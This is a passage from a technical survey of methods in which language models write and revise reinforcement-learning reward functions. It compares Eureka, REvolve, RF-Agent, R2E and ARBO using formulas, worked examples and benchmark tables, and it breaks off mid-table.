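| Distance to nearest fingertip | 2 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward before | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Reward after | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The old version had the wrong sign, so the reward increased as the fingers moved away from the object. A negative weight would have corrected that, but the exponential also keeps the term between 0 and 1 and makes it rise fastest near the object.

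The last edit added a penalty for spinning the object and gave every term a weight:

```
penalty = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0
total = rotation + distance                                # before
total = 0.5*rotation + 0.3*distance - 0.2*penalty          # after
```

For an object 30° from its target and 5 cm from the nearest fingertip, the total reward was 1.21 before this edit. After it, the total is 0.48 at a spin of 0.4, 0.36 at 0.6, and 0.48 at 2. The penalty has the same odd shape as the one in the earlier robot-hand search, and it barely penalizes fast spinning.

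The new weights also make orientation count more than distance, whereas previously they counted equally. A better score after this edit could therefore come from the penalty, the new weights or luck.

### Mostly weights

Most rewards that language models write are weighted sums of components:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_m r_m$$

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that additional rounds bring diminishing returns and suggests this is probably because later rounds mainly tune the weights and seldom make large structural changes.

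Adjusting the weights only changes how much each existing component counts relative to the others. In the cube-lifting reward, for example, no choice of weights could replace the 5 cm condition, which stops the agent from earning credit for flicking the cube into the air.

Eureka's prompt probably encourages small edits, since it asks for a complete rewrite only if success stays near zero.

Diminishing returns would also occur in a search with no feedback. If all reward scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of the eight rewards in the first round would lie, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The best so far would lie 1.77, 1.95, 2.07 and 2.16 standard deviations above it after two, three, four and five rounds, so the second round would add 0.34 and the fifth only 0.09. Many of the BIRD tasks also leave little room for improvement after a good first round.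 The weights may explain part of the diminishing returns, but the shape of the improvement curve can't show how much.

Yang and colleagues report that Eureka's results got worse in 23% of Isaac Gym tasks, and that in 75% of these cases the model had changed only numbers in the reward code. (There are only nine such tasks, so the percentages probably refer to something smaller, such as rounds.) On the humanoid, the model kept alternating between a few sets of constants without settling on one. Eureka's prompt contains only the latest winning reward function, so the model had no record of having tried those values before.

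The 75% would be more informative if we also knew what share of successful edits changed only numbers. If three quarters of all edits change only numbers, such edits are no more likely than others to do harm. They can also help, as in the two-handed passing task, where changing two constants raised the success rate from 33% to 64%.

Some systems explicitly instruct the language model to make structural changes. RF-Agent has separate instructions for changing a reward's structure, changing its weights, and combining it with other successful rewards. BIRD tested parts of this approach during the development of ERA-U. A configuration with the separate instructions scored 0.05 above RDA, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.19. One that combined successful rewards scored 0.15 above RDA, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.28. The intervals overlap too much to show which kind of edit is better.

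### Borrowing components and fitting weights to preferences

In *R\**, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025; a different team from Li, Tan and Wang) treat a reward's structure and its numbers as separate problems. The language model still writes and revises rewards, but the system also keeps an archive of earlier ones. A quarter of each batch comes from crossover, in which a program copies a component from one archived reward into another without calling the model.

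If one reward function has a good term for gripping a cube and another has a good term for carrying it, Eureka keeps one function and deletes the other. Crossover can put both terms in the same function, but their scales may not match, which is one reason to fit the numerical parameters afterwards.

For the fitting, the language model writes five critics, which are programs that compare two short segments of recorded behaviour. *R\** keeps a verdict when at least three critics agree. If every critic had to choose one segment, at least three would always agree, so the rule can reject a pair only if critics may also return a tie or no answer.

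The system then adjusts the reward's numerical parameters $\theta$ to match the verdicts. It uses the Bradley-Terry model again, with a segment's strength equal to the exponential of its total reward $R_\theta$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(A)}}{e^{R_\theta(A)} + e^{R_\theta(B)}}$$

Suppose a reward has an approach term and a lifting term, each with a weight of 1. In segment A, the arm raises the cube, and the approach term adds up to 10 and the lifting term to 2. In segment B, the arm hovers beside the cube, and the terms add up to 14 and 0. The totals are 12 and 14, so the formula gives A a 12% chance of being preferred. If the critics chose A, the fit should raise that chance. One gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the approach weight to 0.65 and raises the lifting weight to 1.18, which raises the chance to 44%.

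The formula has a gradient because it depends only on the reward and the recordings. The fit takes little compute because it requires no policy training. But the method assumes, as CARD and EvoNav do, that a reward which ranks old behaviour correctly will train a good policy. The critics may also share mistakes, as LEARN-Opt's analysers may, because one model writes them all.

Agents learned faster and succeeded more often with R\*'s rewards than with Eureka's on eight manipulation tasks from the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used. However, R\* did worse than Eureka in Li, Tan and Wang's comparison.

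An earlier method, *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), started from Text2Reward's functions and updated their parameters at intervals while the policy was still training. The updates used disagreements between the reward function's ranking of attempts and the language model's. Policies trained this way ended up performing better than policies trained with fixed parameters. The paper compares this to a curriculum, because the weights can shift as the robot masters one part of the task and moves on to the next.

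*MLREF* (2026) reuses the components themselves. It keeps a pool of them, refines them from round to round, and can roll back a merge. On 17 tasks, it beat earlier language-model methods by an average of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. The reflection step was particularly important in its ablations, so the pool does not replace good feedback.

### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

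Yang and colleagues also separate components from weights, but they test the weights by training policies. In the outer loop, the language model proposes sets of components, and a filter removes near-duplicates. In the inner loop, a numerical optimiser tries different weights for each remaining set. The language model then uses the results to revise the components.

The inner loop uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for problems in which every trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the weights tried so far. For any untried setting, this model gives a predicted score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for how far off the prediction may be. If $y^*$ is the best score so far, the expected improvement is

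$$\mathrm{EI} = \sigma\left[\varphi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)\right], \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. The basic method tries the setting with the highest value next.

Suppose the best success rate so far is 60%. The optimiser predicts 62% for one setting, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 55% for another, with a standard deviation of 15. Their expected improvements over the best so far are 2.2 and 3.8 points. The optimiser tries the second because it might be much better, although it will probably be worse. A language model reading a list of past results has no comparable procedure for deciding when an option that will probably do worse is still worth a training run.

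Yang and colleagues modify this with the uncertainty score $U_j$ of each component, which is high when few other drafts contain anything similar. They use the scores to rescale distances in the statistical model, and they multiply the expected improvement by

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j U_j(\theta_j - \theta_j^*)^2\Big)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the proposed weight and $\theta_j^*$ the best one so far. Moving a weight by 1 multiplies the expected improvement by 0.37 if $U_j = 1$ and by 0.78 if $U_j = 0.25$. The search therefore stays closer to the best known weight for unusual components. It isn't obvious why the rarity of a component should say anything about how sensitive the task score is to its weight. In practice, the modified optimiser matched or beat the ordinary one on the Isaac Gym tasks with 80% of the training runs.

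The full system had a much larger advantage over Eureka. All methods used DeepSeek-V3, and the performance figures are for equal numbers of policy trainings.

| Benchmark and measure | Human-written reward | Text2Reward | Eureka | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, human-normalised score | 1.000 | 1.553 | 1.607 | 3.424 |
| Isaac Gym, trainings to reach peak | – | 72.9 | 68.7 | 39.5 |
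| Two-handed tasks, success rate | 45.9% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 67.5% |
| Two-handed tasks, trainings to reach peak | – | 84.5 | 80.1 | 57.8 |
| ManiSkill2, success rate | 43.4% | 55.4% | 44.9% | 79.2% |
| ManiSkill2, trainings to reach peak | – | 106.7 | 98.7 | 32.3 |

Yang and colleagues report gains over Eureka of 132%, 45% and 76%. The last two match the table, but the Isaac Gym scores give 113% rather than 132%. The Isaac Gym average is also the least reliable of the three results. At 3.424, it exceeds the limit of 3 per task that Ma and colleagues used in their headline figure, so one or two tasks with weak reference rewards may account for much of it. The success rates don't have this problem and also show substantial gains.

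In an ablation on six tasks, Yang and colleagues kept the two loops but had the language model choose the weights in the inner loop, using a Eureka-style prompt. With the same number of training runs, this did worse than Bayesian optimisation. The numerical method therefore contributes to the gains, beyond any effect of giving the weights their own loop.

This fits the Gran Turismo result, where most rewards became nearly identical to the best one once their weights were adjusted. The ablation may apply less to current models, since it used DeepSeek-V3, which dates from December 2024, and nobody has repeated it with a model like Claude Opus 5. The optimiser also needs a numerical score for every trained policy, so it depends on the task score at least as much as Eureka does.

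### Does the search rediscover the human reward?

If people had already found the best reward for a task, we might expect a good search to move towards it. BIRD tests this with EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions.

EPIC first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. Suppose two reward functions are identical except that one also adds a fixed amount for each centimetre the robot moves towards a cube and subtracts the same amount for each centimetre it moves away. A robot that approaches the cube and then returns to where it started gains nothing from the extra term. Such terms, called potential-based shaping, can speed up learning but don't change the best policy, so EPIC removes them.

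It then computes both rewards on the same sample of transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next, and takes their correlation $\rho$. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards that always rise and fall in proportion have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71, and exact opposites 1. The formula also works backwards, which makes BIRD's distances easier to interpret:

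| Compared with the reference reward | EPIC distance | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, RDA and CARD on Meta-World | About 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Gran Turismo system on Meta-World | About 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Random rewards on Meta-World | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| All four systems on MuJoCo | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.82 to 0.60 |
| Random rewards on MuJoCo | 0.74 | −0.10 |

These figures cover all ten Meta-World tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, with ten searches per task. The model is not given the reference reward during the search, but its own rewards are far closer to it than would be expected by chance. This may be because there is a limited number of sensible ways to reward reaching for an object and moving it. The benchmarks' rewards may also have been in Claude Opus 5's training data.

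Revision did not generally bring the rewards closer. On Meta-World, every system's average distance rose slightly over five rounds, by at most 0.06. Among the 40 combinations of system and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Chance alone would produce about one of each. On MuJoCo, the distance rose by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08 for RDA, and did not change for the Gran Turismo system. It fell by 0.10 for CARD, mainly because CARD's first rewards for two of the tasks were hardly better than random.

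The paper offers this as further evidence that later rounds make only small changes. The evidence is indirect, because a reward can change a lot while staying the same distance from the reference. Changing only the weights can also move a reward a fair distance. If a reward has two independent components that vary equally, doubling one weight puts the new version 0.16 away from the old one. Measuring the distance between each winner and its parent would be a better test.

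Getting closer to the reference would not necessarily have helped, since EPIC distance had almost no correlation with the task score overall, though on individual tasks the correlation reached 0.4 in either direction. This is likely because the transitions used to compute the distance come from competent policies, so it mostly reflects how two rewards differ in the states that a trained robot visits. An untrained robot spends its time in other states, and a reward that gives no guidance there may never produce a competent policy.

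In 2023, Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's successful rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively. This seems quite different, but they measured correlation in another way. They correlated the two raw rewards, without removing shaping, over every transition from a training run under Eureka's reward, including the clumsy early attempts.

That last choice can make a large difference. Suppose two rewards share a term for success, and one also has an independent shaping term that varies three times as much. Their raw correlation is only 0.32, but their EPIC distance is 0.

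The form of a term matters too. The cabinet reward contained $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open. This term always increases with $x$, but its correlation with $x$ is only 0.76 over evenly spread positions up to the success threshold.

The two studies also used different tasks and models. Eureka's correlations were lowest on complicated robots, and the EPIC analysis includes no humanoids or dexterous hands. GPT-4 may have written stranger rewards than Claude Opus 5 does. Computing both measures on the same rewards and transitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

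Ma and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a sign that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition. One of their examples suggests a less flattering explanation. It is a reward for the robot hand with a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalised score of 1.45. Its code treats the dot product of the two quaternions, $q$, as a distance between 0 and 1. The orientation term is $e^{-0.5\min(q,\,1-q)}$, which gives these values:

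| Object's orientation | Dot product | Orientation term |
|---|---|---|
| On target | 1 | 1.00 |
| 120° from target | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 180° from target | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° from target, opposite sign | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| On target, opposite sign | −1 | 1.65 |

The term can give as much reward for the worst possible orientation as for the right one. But it gives the most when the object is on target and the quaternions have opposite signs, a case that a comment in the code wrongly rules out. An agent could learn to turn the object correctly by moving toward that maximum. The low correlation may therefore be partly due to a programming mistake that happened to leave the agent a way to reach the target.

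## Choosing which candidates to build on

The search has to choose which earlier reward to show the language model for editing. Eureka always shows the highest-scoring reward from the latest round. Later systems keep more rewards and choose among them in more complicated ways, because a reward that scores badly now may still lead to a better one.

### The case against keeping one winner

With its original settings, Eureka tests up to 80 rewards per search. Only the winners of the first four rounds enter a later prompt, so the prompts leave out the results of the other 76. Hazra and colleagues object that this wastes training runs and can trap the search near the first decent reward it finds. They also argue that Eureka is more a greedy search than an evolutionary one, because it has no lasting population and never combines two parents. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, point out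 that a round's winner replaces the previous round's winner even when it is worse.

Noise is another reason to keep more than one reward. Suppose policies trained on one reward succeed in 60% of attempts on average, policies trained on another succeed in 50%, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The worse reward will get the higher score about 24% of the time, and Eureka will then discard the better one.

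Li and colleagues, who developed ARBO, pooled 684 reward functions from searches on seven two-handed manipulation tasks and found that 77% neither improved on the best result so far nor entered a later prompt. These searches used a tree, like RF-Agent's, rather than Eureka's rule.

The figure is a weaker criticism than it seems, because most rewards in any search fail to set a record. If 98 rewards, the average per task here, arrived in random order of quality, only about five would beat everything before them. A search can also do well without using most of its results. Li and colleagues ran Eureka with batches of four, which automatically keeps about three quarters of the rewards out of later prompts, and it was still the best of the five existing methods they tested.

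The main systems differ in what they keep and what they show the model:

| System | What it keeps | What the next prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The latest winner | That reward |
| REvolve | Rewards that score at least their group's average | One or two rewards from one group |
| RF-Agent | Every reward, arranged in a tree | Up to four rewards |
| R2E | The best five rewards | One or two of the five |
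| ARBO | Every reward and its training record | Whatever the agent looks up |

### REvolve's islands

REvolve divides its rewards into separate groups called islands, so that different designs can develop without competing directly. The first 16 rewards go to 13 islands at random. The program then produces each new reward as follows:

1. It chooses between mutation and crossover with equal probability.
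2. It picks an island, favouring those with higher average scores.
3. It picks one parent from that island for mutation, or two for crossover, again favouring high scores.
4. The language model changes one component of the single parent, or combines the best components of the two.
5. After a training run, the new reward joins the island if it scores at least the island's average.

Hazra and colleagues add a new reward to an island only if it scores above the island's average. They chose the average instead of the maximum to preserve variety. If an island has rewards that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, a new reward that scores 0.62 gets in and raises the average to 0.605, but one that scores 0.55 is rejected. Rewards also move between islands from time to time.

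The bar excludes nothing if every reward on an island scores zero, since a new reward that also scores zero still meets the average. On a task with a very sparse score, the islands therefore fill up with rewards that score zero until some policy succeeds.

Thirteen islands are also a lot for 16 rewards. If the rewards are placed at random, only four or five islands start with the two that crossover needs.

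The automatic versions of REvolve and Eureka, which use no human feedback, can be compared fairly because both trained the same number of policies. Ratings from the final human evaluation imply that people would prefer REvolve's policy over Eureka's about 66% of the time in driving and 61% in both the humanoid and door tasks. In driving, search with both mutation and crossover did best, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone. These results all come from only two seeds.

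### RF-Agent's tree

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Every reward stays in a tree, attached to the reward it came from. To choose what to revise, the program starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child $c$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(c) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N(p)+1)}{N(c)}} + \sigma(v_c)\right)$$

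until it reaches a reward with no children.

The first term is the child's value $Q$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The square root is larger for children that the search has visited less often. $N(c)$ counts visits to the child, and $N(p)$ counts visits to its parent. The last term, $v_c$, is a language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy, and the function $\sigma$ puts these estimates on a common scale. The estimates help early in a search, when nearly every score may be zero. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on.

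Suppose a parent has had 20 visits, 16 through child A and four through child B. Their rescaled values are 0.875 and 0.625, and their rescaled estimates are 0.45 and 0.55. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the totals are

$$A: 0.875 + 0.4(0.617 + 0.45) = 1.30$$

$$B: 0.625 + 0.4(1.234 + 0.55) = 1.34$$

The search tries B, although A has done better so far. With $\lambda = 0.1$, A's total is 0.98 and B's is 0.80, so the search returns to A. When Li and colleagues tested RF-Agent, they lowered $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.1 during the search, so the preference could reverse in this way.

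After each training run, the program also updates the values of earlier rewards:

$$Q(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s) + \eta \max_{\text{children}} Q$$

If $\eta$ is 0.5 and a reward worth 0.3 has a child worth 0.7, the parent's value rises to 0.5. A mediocre reward can therefore gain value by leading to a good one, which Eureka's rule doesn't allow.

The model can change the chosen reward's structure or weights, combine it with other successful rewards, continue the line of edits that led to it, or write a reward that differs in structure from those in other branches.

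When Gao and colleagues replaced the selection formula with a greedy rule or with one of two fixed orders for working through the tree, each alternative did much worse on at least one of three tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found weaker effects when it added parts of RF-Agent to a system based on RDA. The tree alone scored 0.08 above RDA (95% interval −0.06 to 0.21), and all five mechanisms together scored 0.10 above it (−0.04 to 0.22). Some searches with a tree failed completely at inserting a peg or opening a drawer.

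The BIRD tests may have been too short for tree search to help. RF-Agent writes eight rewards at a time, so with 40 rewards it chooses which ones to build on only four times. Gao and colleagues gave it 80 rewards on the Isaac Gym tasks and 512 on the two-handed tasks.

### R2E's assigned roles

R2E keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring rewards and gives the language model one of three roles. The Explorer reads the best reward and one other from the pool and must propose something different. The Guardian reads only the best reward and makes cautious changes, such as rescaling a component that is too large. The Evolver combines the best reward with another from the pool.

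The first round has no roles. The next four rounds of 16 rewards divide the work like this:

| Round | Explorer | Guardian | Evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The roles produce different rewards. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards scored an average of 4.9, with a wide spread, while the Guardian's averaged 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. On a two-handed lifting task, every reward from the first round scored zero. The Explorer then found one that worked, the Guardian improved it considerably, and the Evolver produced the best one. The lifting task is a good example of why a search might need both bold and cautious edits, but Chang and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

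Enlarging R2E's pool from five rewards to 16 reduced the ant's speed from 7.26 to 3.84 and success at handling a pen from 90% to 56%. Chang and colleagues explain that a large pool admits mediocre rewards, which then become parents. A pool of three was also slightly worse than a pool of five.

A fixed division of roles did worse than the changing schedule on all four tasks. However, the figures for R2E's default settings are the same in all these comparisons, so if the searches with those settings happened to go well, every alternative would look worse.

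### One cabinet and two rankings

Gao and colleagues compared their system with Eureka and REvolve on Isaac Gym, and Chang and colleagues did the same with theirs. Both allowed 80 rewards per search. The table gives the reported human-normalised averages, with averages that leave out the cabinet task in parentheses. The first two columns come from Gao and colleagues and the third from Chang and colleagues.

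| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 (0.83) | 2.00 (1.19) | 1.46 (1.13) |
| REvolve | 0.67 (0.88) | 2.03 (1.11) | 1.85 (1.19) |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 (1.25) | 2.68 (1.34) | 2.15 (1.26) |
| R2E | – | – | 2.49 (1.36) |

The cabinet task dominates the reported averages because neither team capped normalised scores at 3, as Ma and colleagues did. RF-Agent's 79% on that task with GPT-4o becomes a normalised score of 10.7. Two of REvolve's reported averages also don't match its scores on the individual tasks, which average about 1.06 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.97 with Qwen3-Max.

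Without the cabinet, the two new systems rank in the same order, but the gaps are much smaller. RF-Agent leads Eureka by 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, and by about 0.14 with GPT-4o. Switching Eureka from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised its score by 0.36, almost as much as RF-Agent's tree search did with GPT-4o-mini. Eureka and REvolve score close to each other with all three models.

Both teams retrained their final rewards with five seeds, but, as in Narin's tests, this doesn't show how much another search would differ.

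### ARBO: an agent that reads the whole history

The other systems use a fixed rule to decide which earlier rewards the model sees. In ARBO, the model is an agent that can run commands and search files, and it chooses which files to read. The files contain the code, score, component values and error messages of every reward tried so far. The agent also keeps notes on suspected problems and what to try next.

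In each round, the agent chooses what to read, writes a batch of new reward functions and submits them. A separate program trains the policies and adds the results to the history. The agent can't start a training run or alter past results.

Li and colleagues used a fixed schedule, rather than the agent's own judgment, to decide when to try new designs and when to refine the current best reward, because they expected an unsupervised agent to spend too long refining. The agent has to propose structurally new rewards for the first five rounds, and for longer if nothing has worked yet. After that it refines the best one. If 20 rounds in a row bring no improvement, it has to propose new designs again for up to five rounds.

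In their comparison on ten two-handed tasks, every method used the MiniMax-M2.7 model. These are the success rates by task for four of the six systems:

| Task | REvolve | Eureka | RF-Agent | ARBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a cup | 0.920 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Lift a pot | 0.906 | 0.889 | 0.930 | 0.979 |
| Close a door | 0.606 | 0.972 | 0.484 | 1.000 |
| Hand over an object | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.971 |
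| Grasp and place | 0.510 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 0.984 |
| Stack blocks | 0.323 | 0.529 | 0.170 | 0.812 |
| Open a bottle | 0.695 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.988 |
| Pour from a kettle | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Catch underarm | 0.298 | 0.676 | 0.819 | 0.849 |
| Catch side by side | 0.372 | 0.558 | 0.560 | 0.603 |
| Average | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.707 | 0.918 |

ARBO came first or second on every task. Li and colleagues report a gain of 29.9% over the average of the five older methods. The gain over Eureka, the best of the five, is 16%, and more than half of it comes from two tasks, pick-and-place and block stacking.

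The results outside manipulation were mixed. On the power-grid task, ARBO's best policy kept the grid running for the full four weeks in more scenarios than any other method's, and most of the other methods didn't do so in any scenario. On four walking tasks, ARBO led early, but the other methods had nearly caught up by the end.

On traffic signals, all the methods finished at nearly the same level, and ARBO's gain was 0.95 times the others' average. Traffic delays give feedback at every step, whereas the power grid score is very sparse. Li and colleagues conclude that reading the history helps most when feedback is sparse and the agent has to work out why rewards failed. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied only the sparsity of the score.

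### Which parts of ARBO matter?

Li and colleagues tested seven weaker versions on one task from each domain. One version had no access to the full records of past rewards, and one had no notes. Two used an automatic retrieval system to choose what the agent read. One always refined, one always started afresh, and the last was an ordinary coding agent with the same model and the same number of rewards. The average loss, as a share of ARBO's gain, varied widely:

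| Task | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Traffic signals | 6.0% |
| Two-legged walking | 19.3% |
| Grasp and place | 35.3% |
| Power grid | 57.7% |

Removing the records hurt more than removing the notes on all four tasks. This is the best evidence that past results, including failures, help the model write better rewards. Automatic retrieval usually did better than no records but worse than letting the agent choose.

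The schedule mattered most on the power grid, where the ordinary coding agent and the version that always refined both lost most of the gain. Changing or removing the schedule made no difference on traffic signals.

The manipulation ablation used the task on which ARBO had its largest lead. ARBO's success rate there was 98%, and no older method exceeded 53%. If luck contributed to that result, the weaker versions would look worse by comparison than they are.

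ARBO also needs a capable model. Li and colleagues tried four alternatives to MiniMax-M2.7, and two did poorly, especially on manipulation. These were MiniMax-Text-01, which doesn't reason before answering, and a compressed version of Qwen3-32B. On most tasks, MiniMax-Text-01 used up all its attempts without finding a reward that trained a successful policy or beat the reference reward.

Access to the history may not explain all of ARBO's advantage. Its agent can also read the code that computes the task score, which Eureka's original prompt omits. If the older methods kept their original prompts, ARBO's agent had more information about the goal.

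### Why BIRD and ARBO's tests disagree

The older methods ranked differently in BIRD's tests than in ARBO's. In BIRD's tests, REvolve was the strongest published method overall and fell behind only on HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the others consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the results. In ARBO's tests, Eureka led the older methods and REvolve came fourth of five.

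| | BIRD | ARBO's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trainings per search | 40 | Up to 128 |
| Rewards per round, Eureka and REvolve | 8 | 4 |
| REvolve's memory | Three islands | Archive of up to 13 rewards |
| Model that writes the rewards | Claude Opus 5 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
| Tasks | 21, from four benchmarks | Ten two-handed tasks |
| Searches per method and task | 5 or 10 | 1 |

Longer searches favoured Eureka over REvolve. The reverse should have happened if the usual objection to greedy search is right, because Eureka would have had more time to get stuck and REvolve more time to combine ideas. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that Eureka is less greedy with small batches. It builds on the best reward in each batch even if that reward is worse than its parent, which is more likely in a batch of four than in a batch of eight or 16. Over 32 rounds, this could let the search move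 away from a poor design.

The two versions of REvolve may behave quite differently. BIRD's version uses three islands instead of 13 because, with eight rewards per round, most of the 13 would have contained only one reward. Li and colleagues say their version chooses parents from a single archive, favoring better-ranked rewards.

It isn't clear that islands explain REvolve's lead in BIRD either. In the ablation of 30 design choices, adding a search with two islands had no clear benefit. REvolve also gives the model a simplified description of the environment, while Eureka gives it the full source code, so the lead could come from the prompt.

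BIRD has no tasks with two robot hands, and its tasks outside Meta-World use a detailed reference reward for ranking. The two-handed tasks use a success rate, which may be zero for many rewards, leaving REvolve little basis for choosing parents. Neither study ran Eureka and REvolve with more than one language model, so the model's effect is unknown. In the Isaac Gym comparisons, though, the two methods' results stayed close when the model changed.

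**Repetition.** ARBO's tests used only one search per task, so a single unlucky run can have a large effect. Two tasks, closing the door and catching underarm, account for more than half of Eureka's lead over REvolve. But Eureka did better on seven of the ten tasks, and its average lead was 0.14, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.24 if the tasks are treated as independent. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

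BIRD is better evidence about a typical short search with a strong model, because it has more tasks and repeats every search, but ARBO's tests are more relevant to long searches on difficult manipulation tasks. Running both methods on both sets of tasks, with several searches at 40 trainings and several at 128, would show which differences matter.

### When elaborate selection is worth having

Keeping only the best reward so far seems to be enough for a search of about 40 rewards with a strong model. ERA-S does this, and it clearly beat REvolve in BIRD without using islands or a tree, though its advantage came from other parts of the search. Keeping the best reward so far is a sensible default because it takes almost no extra work and prevents one bad round from undoing earlier progress.

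More elaborate selection makes sense when most rewards fail, the score gives little indication why, and there is enough budget to act on lessons from the failures. The power grid and the harder two-handed tasks fit this description. An agent like ARBO's is the most promising option there, although the evidence comes from one paper that ran one search per task. ARBO's agent reads about 177,000 tokens for every reward it writes, compared with 4,000 for Eureka, but that is reasonable when each training run takes about an hour, as it did on the two-handed tasks.

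The choice also depends on the model. Tree search helped most with GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the search's fixed instructions made up for some of the model's weaknesses. ARBO leaves more decisions to the model, so a weak model is likely to do better with a fixed rule.

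## Evaluation cost and how to spend a fixed budget

However a search chooses its parents, it pays mainly for policy training. The number of simulated steps it needs for one task is

$$\text{steps} = \text{restarts} \times N \times K \times T$$

where $N$ is the number of rounds, $K$ the number of candidates per round and $T$ the number of steps in each policy training. In 2023, Eureka used five restarts, five rounds and 16 candidates, so one task needed up to $5 \times 5 \times 16 = 400$ trainings. A BIRD search has no restarts and needs $1 \times 5 \times 8 = 40$. At the usual one million steps per training, that is 40 million steps. Assistax uses 20 million steps per training, so a search there takes 800 million.

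The formula gives an upper limit because candidates that fail the checks before training use almost no compute. It leaves out retraining with the final reward and running the language model.

### From steps to hours

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports the computing time for its main experiments, partly measured and partly estimated from measured rates. The last column shows the average computing time per search.

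| Benchmark | Hardware for one training | Searches | Total hours | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 8 virtual processors | 800 | 4,200 | 5.3 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 8 virtual processors | 400 | 1,400 | 3.5 |
| Assistax | One H200 graphics processor | 214 | 1,600 | 7.5 |
| HumanoidBench | One H200 graphics processor | 93 | 2,200 | 24 |

The first two totals are in the paper's "CPU-cell-hours", which seem to be hours on one group of eight virtual processors. Those two averages are slightly low for a full search because they include CARD's much shorter searches.

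The number of training steps is a poor guide to training time when the simulators differ. Training on HumanoidBench takes about 35 minutes for one million steps. Training on Assistax takes about 11 minutes for 20 million steps, because the whole training run is compiled into a single program on the GPU. A HumanoidBench step therefore takes about 60 times as long.

The language model used about 2.2 billion tokens over about 1,500 searches, or roughly 1.5 million per search. On Meta-World, where a search needs only five hours on eight ordinary processors, the tokens may well cost more than the training.

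Harder simulations reverse that balance. In Li and colleagues' comparison, average training time ranged from 9 minutes for a single traffic junction to 134 minutes for pouring from a kettle with two hands. At that rate, training the 128 candidates for the kettle task one after another would take 286 hours.

Gran Turismo takes the longest to train, at about ten days for a full training. One Eureka search with 80 full trainings would take 800 days on one set of equipment, and all five restarts would take about 11 years. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues trained only 20 agents per search, each for a fifth of the full length, using 40 days of machine time. They then trained the final reward three times at full length, using another 30 days.

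### Width against depth

A search with a fixed number of trainings can be wide, with many candidates in a few rounds, or deep, with a few candidates in many rounds. A wider search gives the model more independent attempts at the same prompt but fewer chances to learn from training results.

The choice also affects how long the search takes. Candidates in one round can train at the same time if there are enough machines, but the next round can't start until they finish. If each training run takes two days, five rounds of four candidates take ten days, while one round of 20 takes two.

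Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with one round of 32. Two rounds gave better rewards on both of Eureka's benchmarks, so they concluded that the evolutionary part of the method was "indispensable" to its final performance.

BIRD tests the same question on a larger scale by running Eureka on all ten Meta-World tasks with 80 candidates, split in six ways from 80 rounds of one to a single round of 80. The number of rounds affects nothing else in these searches, so the first 16 candidates of a longer search also show what a budget of 16 would have achieved.

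With 16 candidates, the way they were divided into rounds made no clear difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. The published methods hadn't mastered these three tasks or a fourth, pushing an object, where a wide search looked slightly better, but by no more than the variation between searches. They had mastered the remaining six, and feedback can't help much when one of the first drafts already solves the task.

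With 80 candidates, any advantage from running more rounds is hard to detect. The table shows how the best task success differs from that of five rounds of 16 candidates, with 95% intervals. The last column covers pushing, picking and placing, and inserting a peg.

| Candidates in each round | All ten tasks | Three harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
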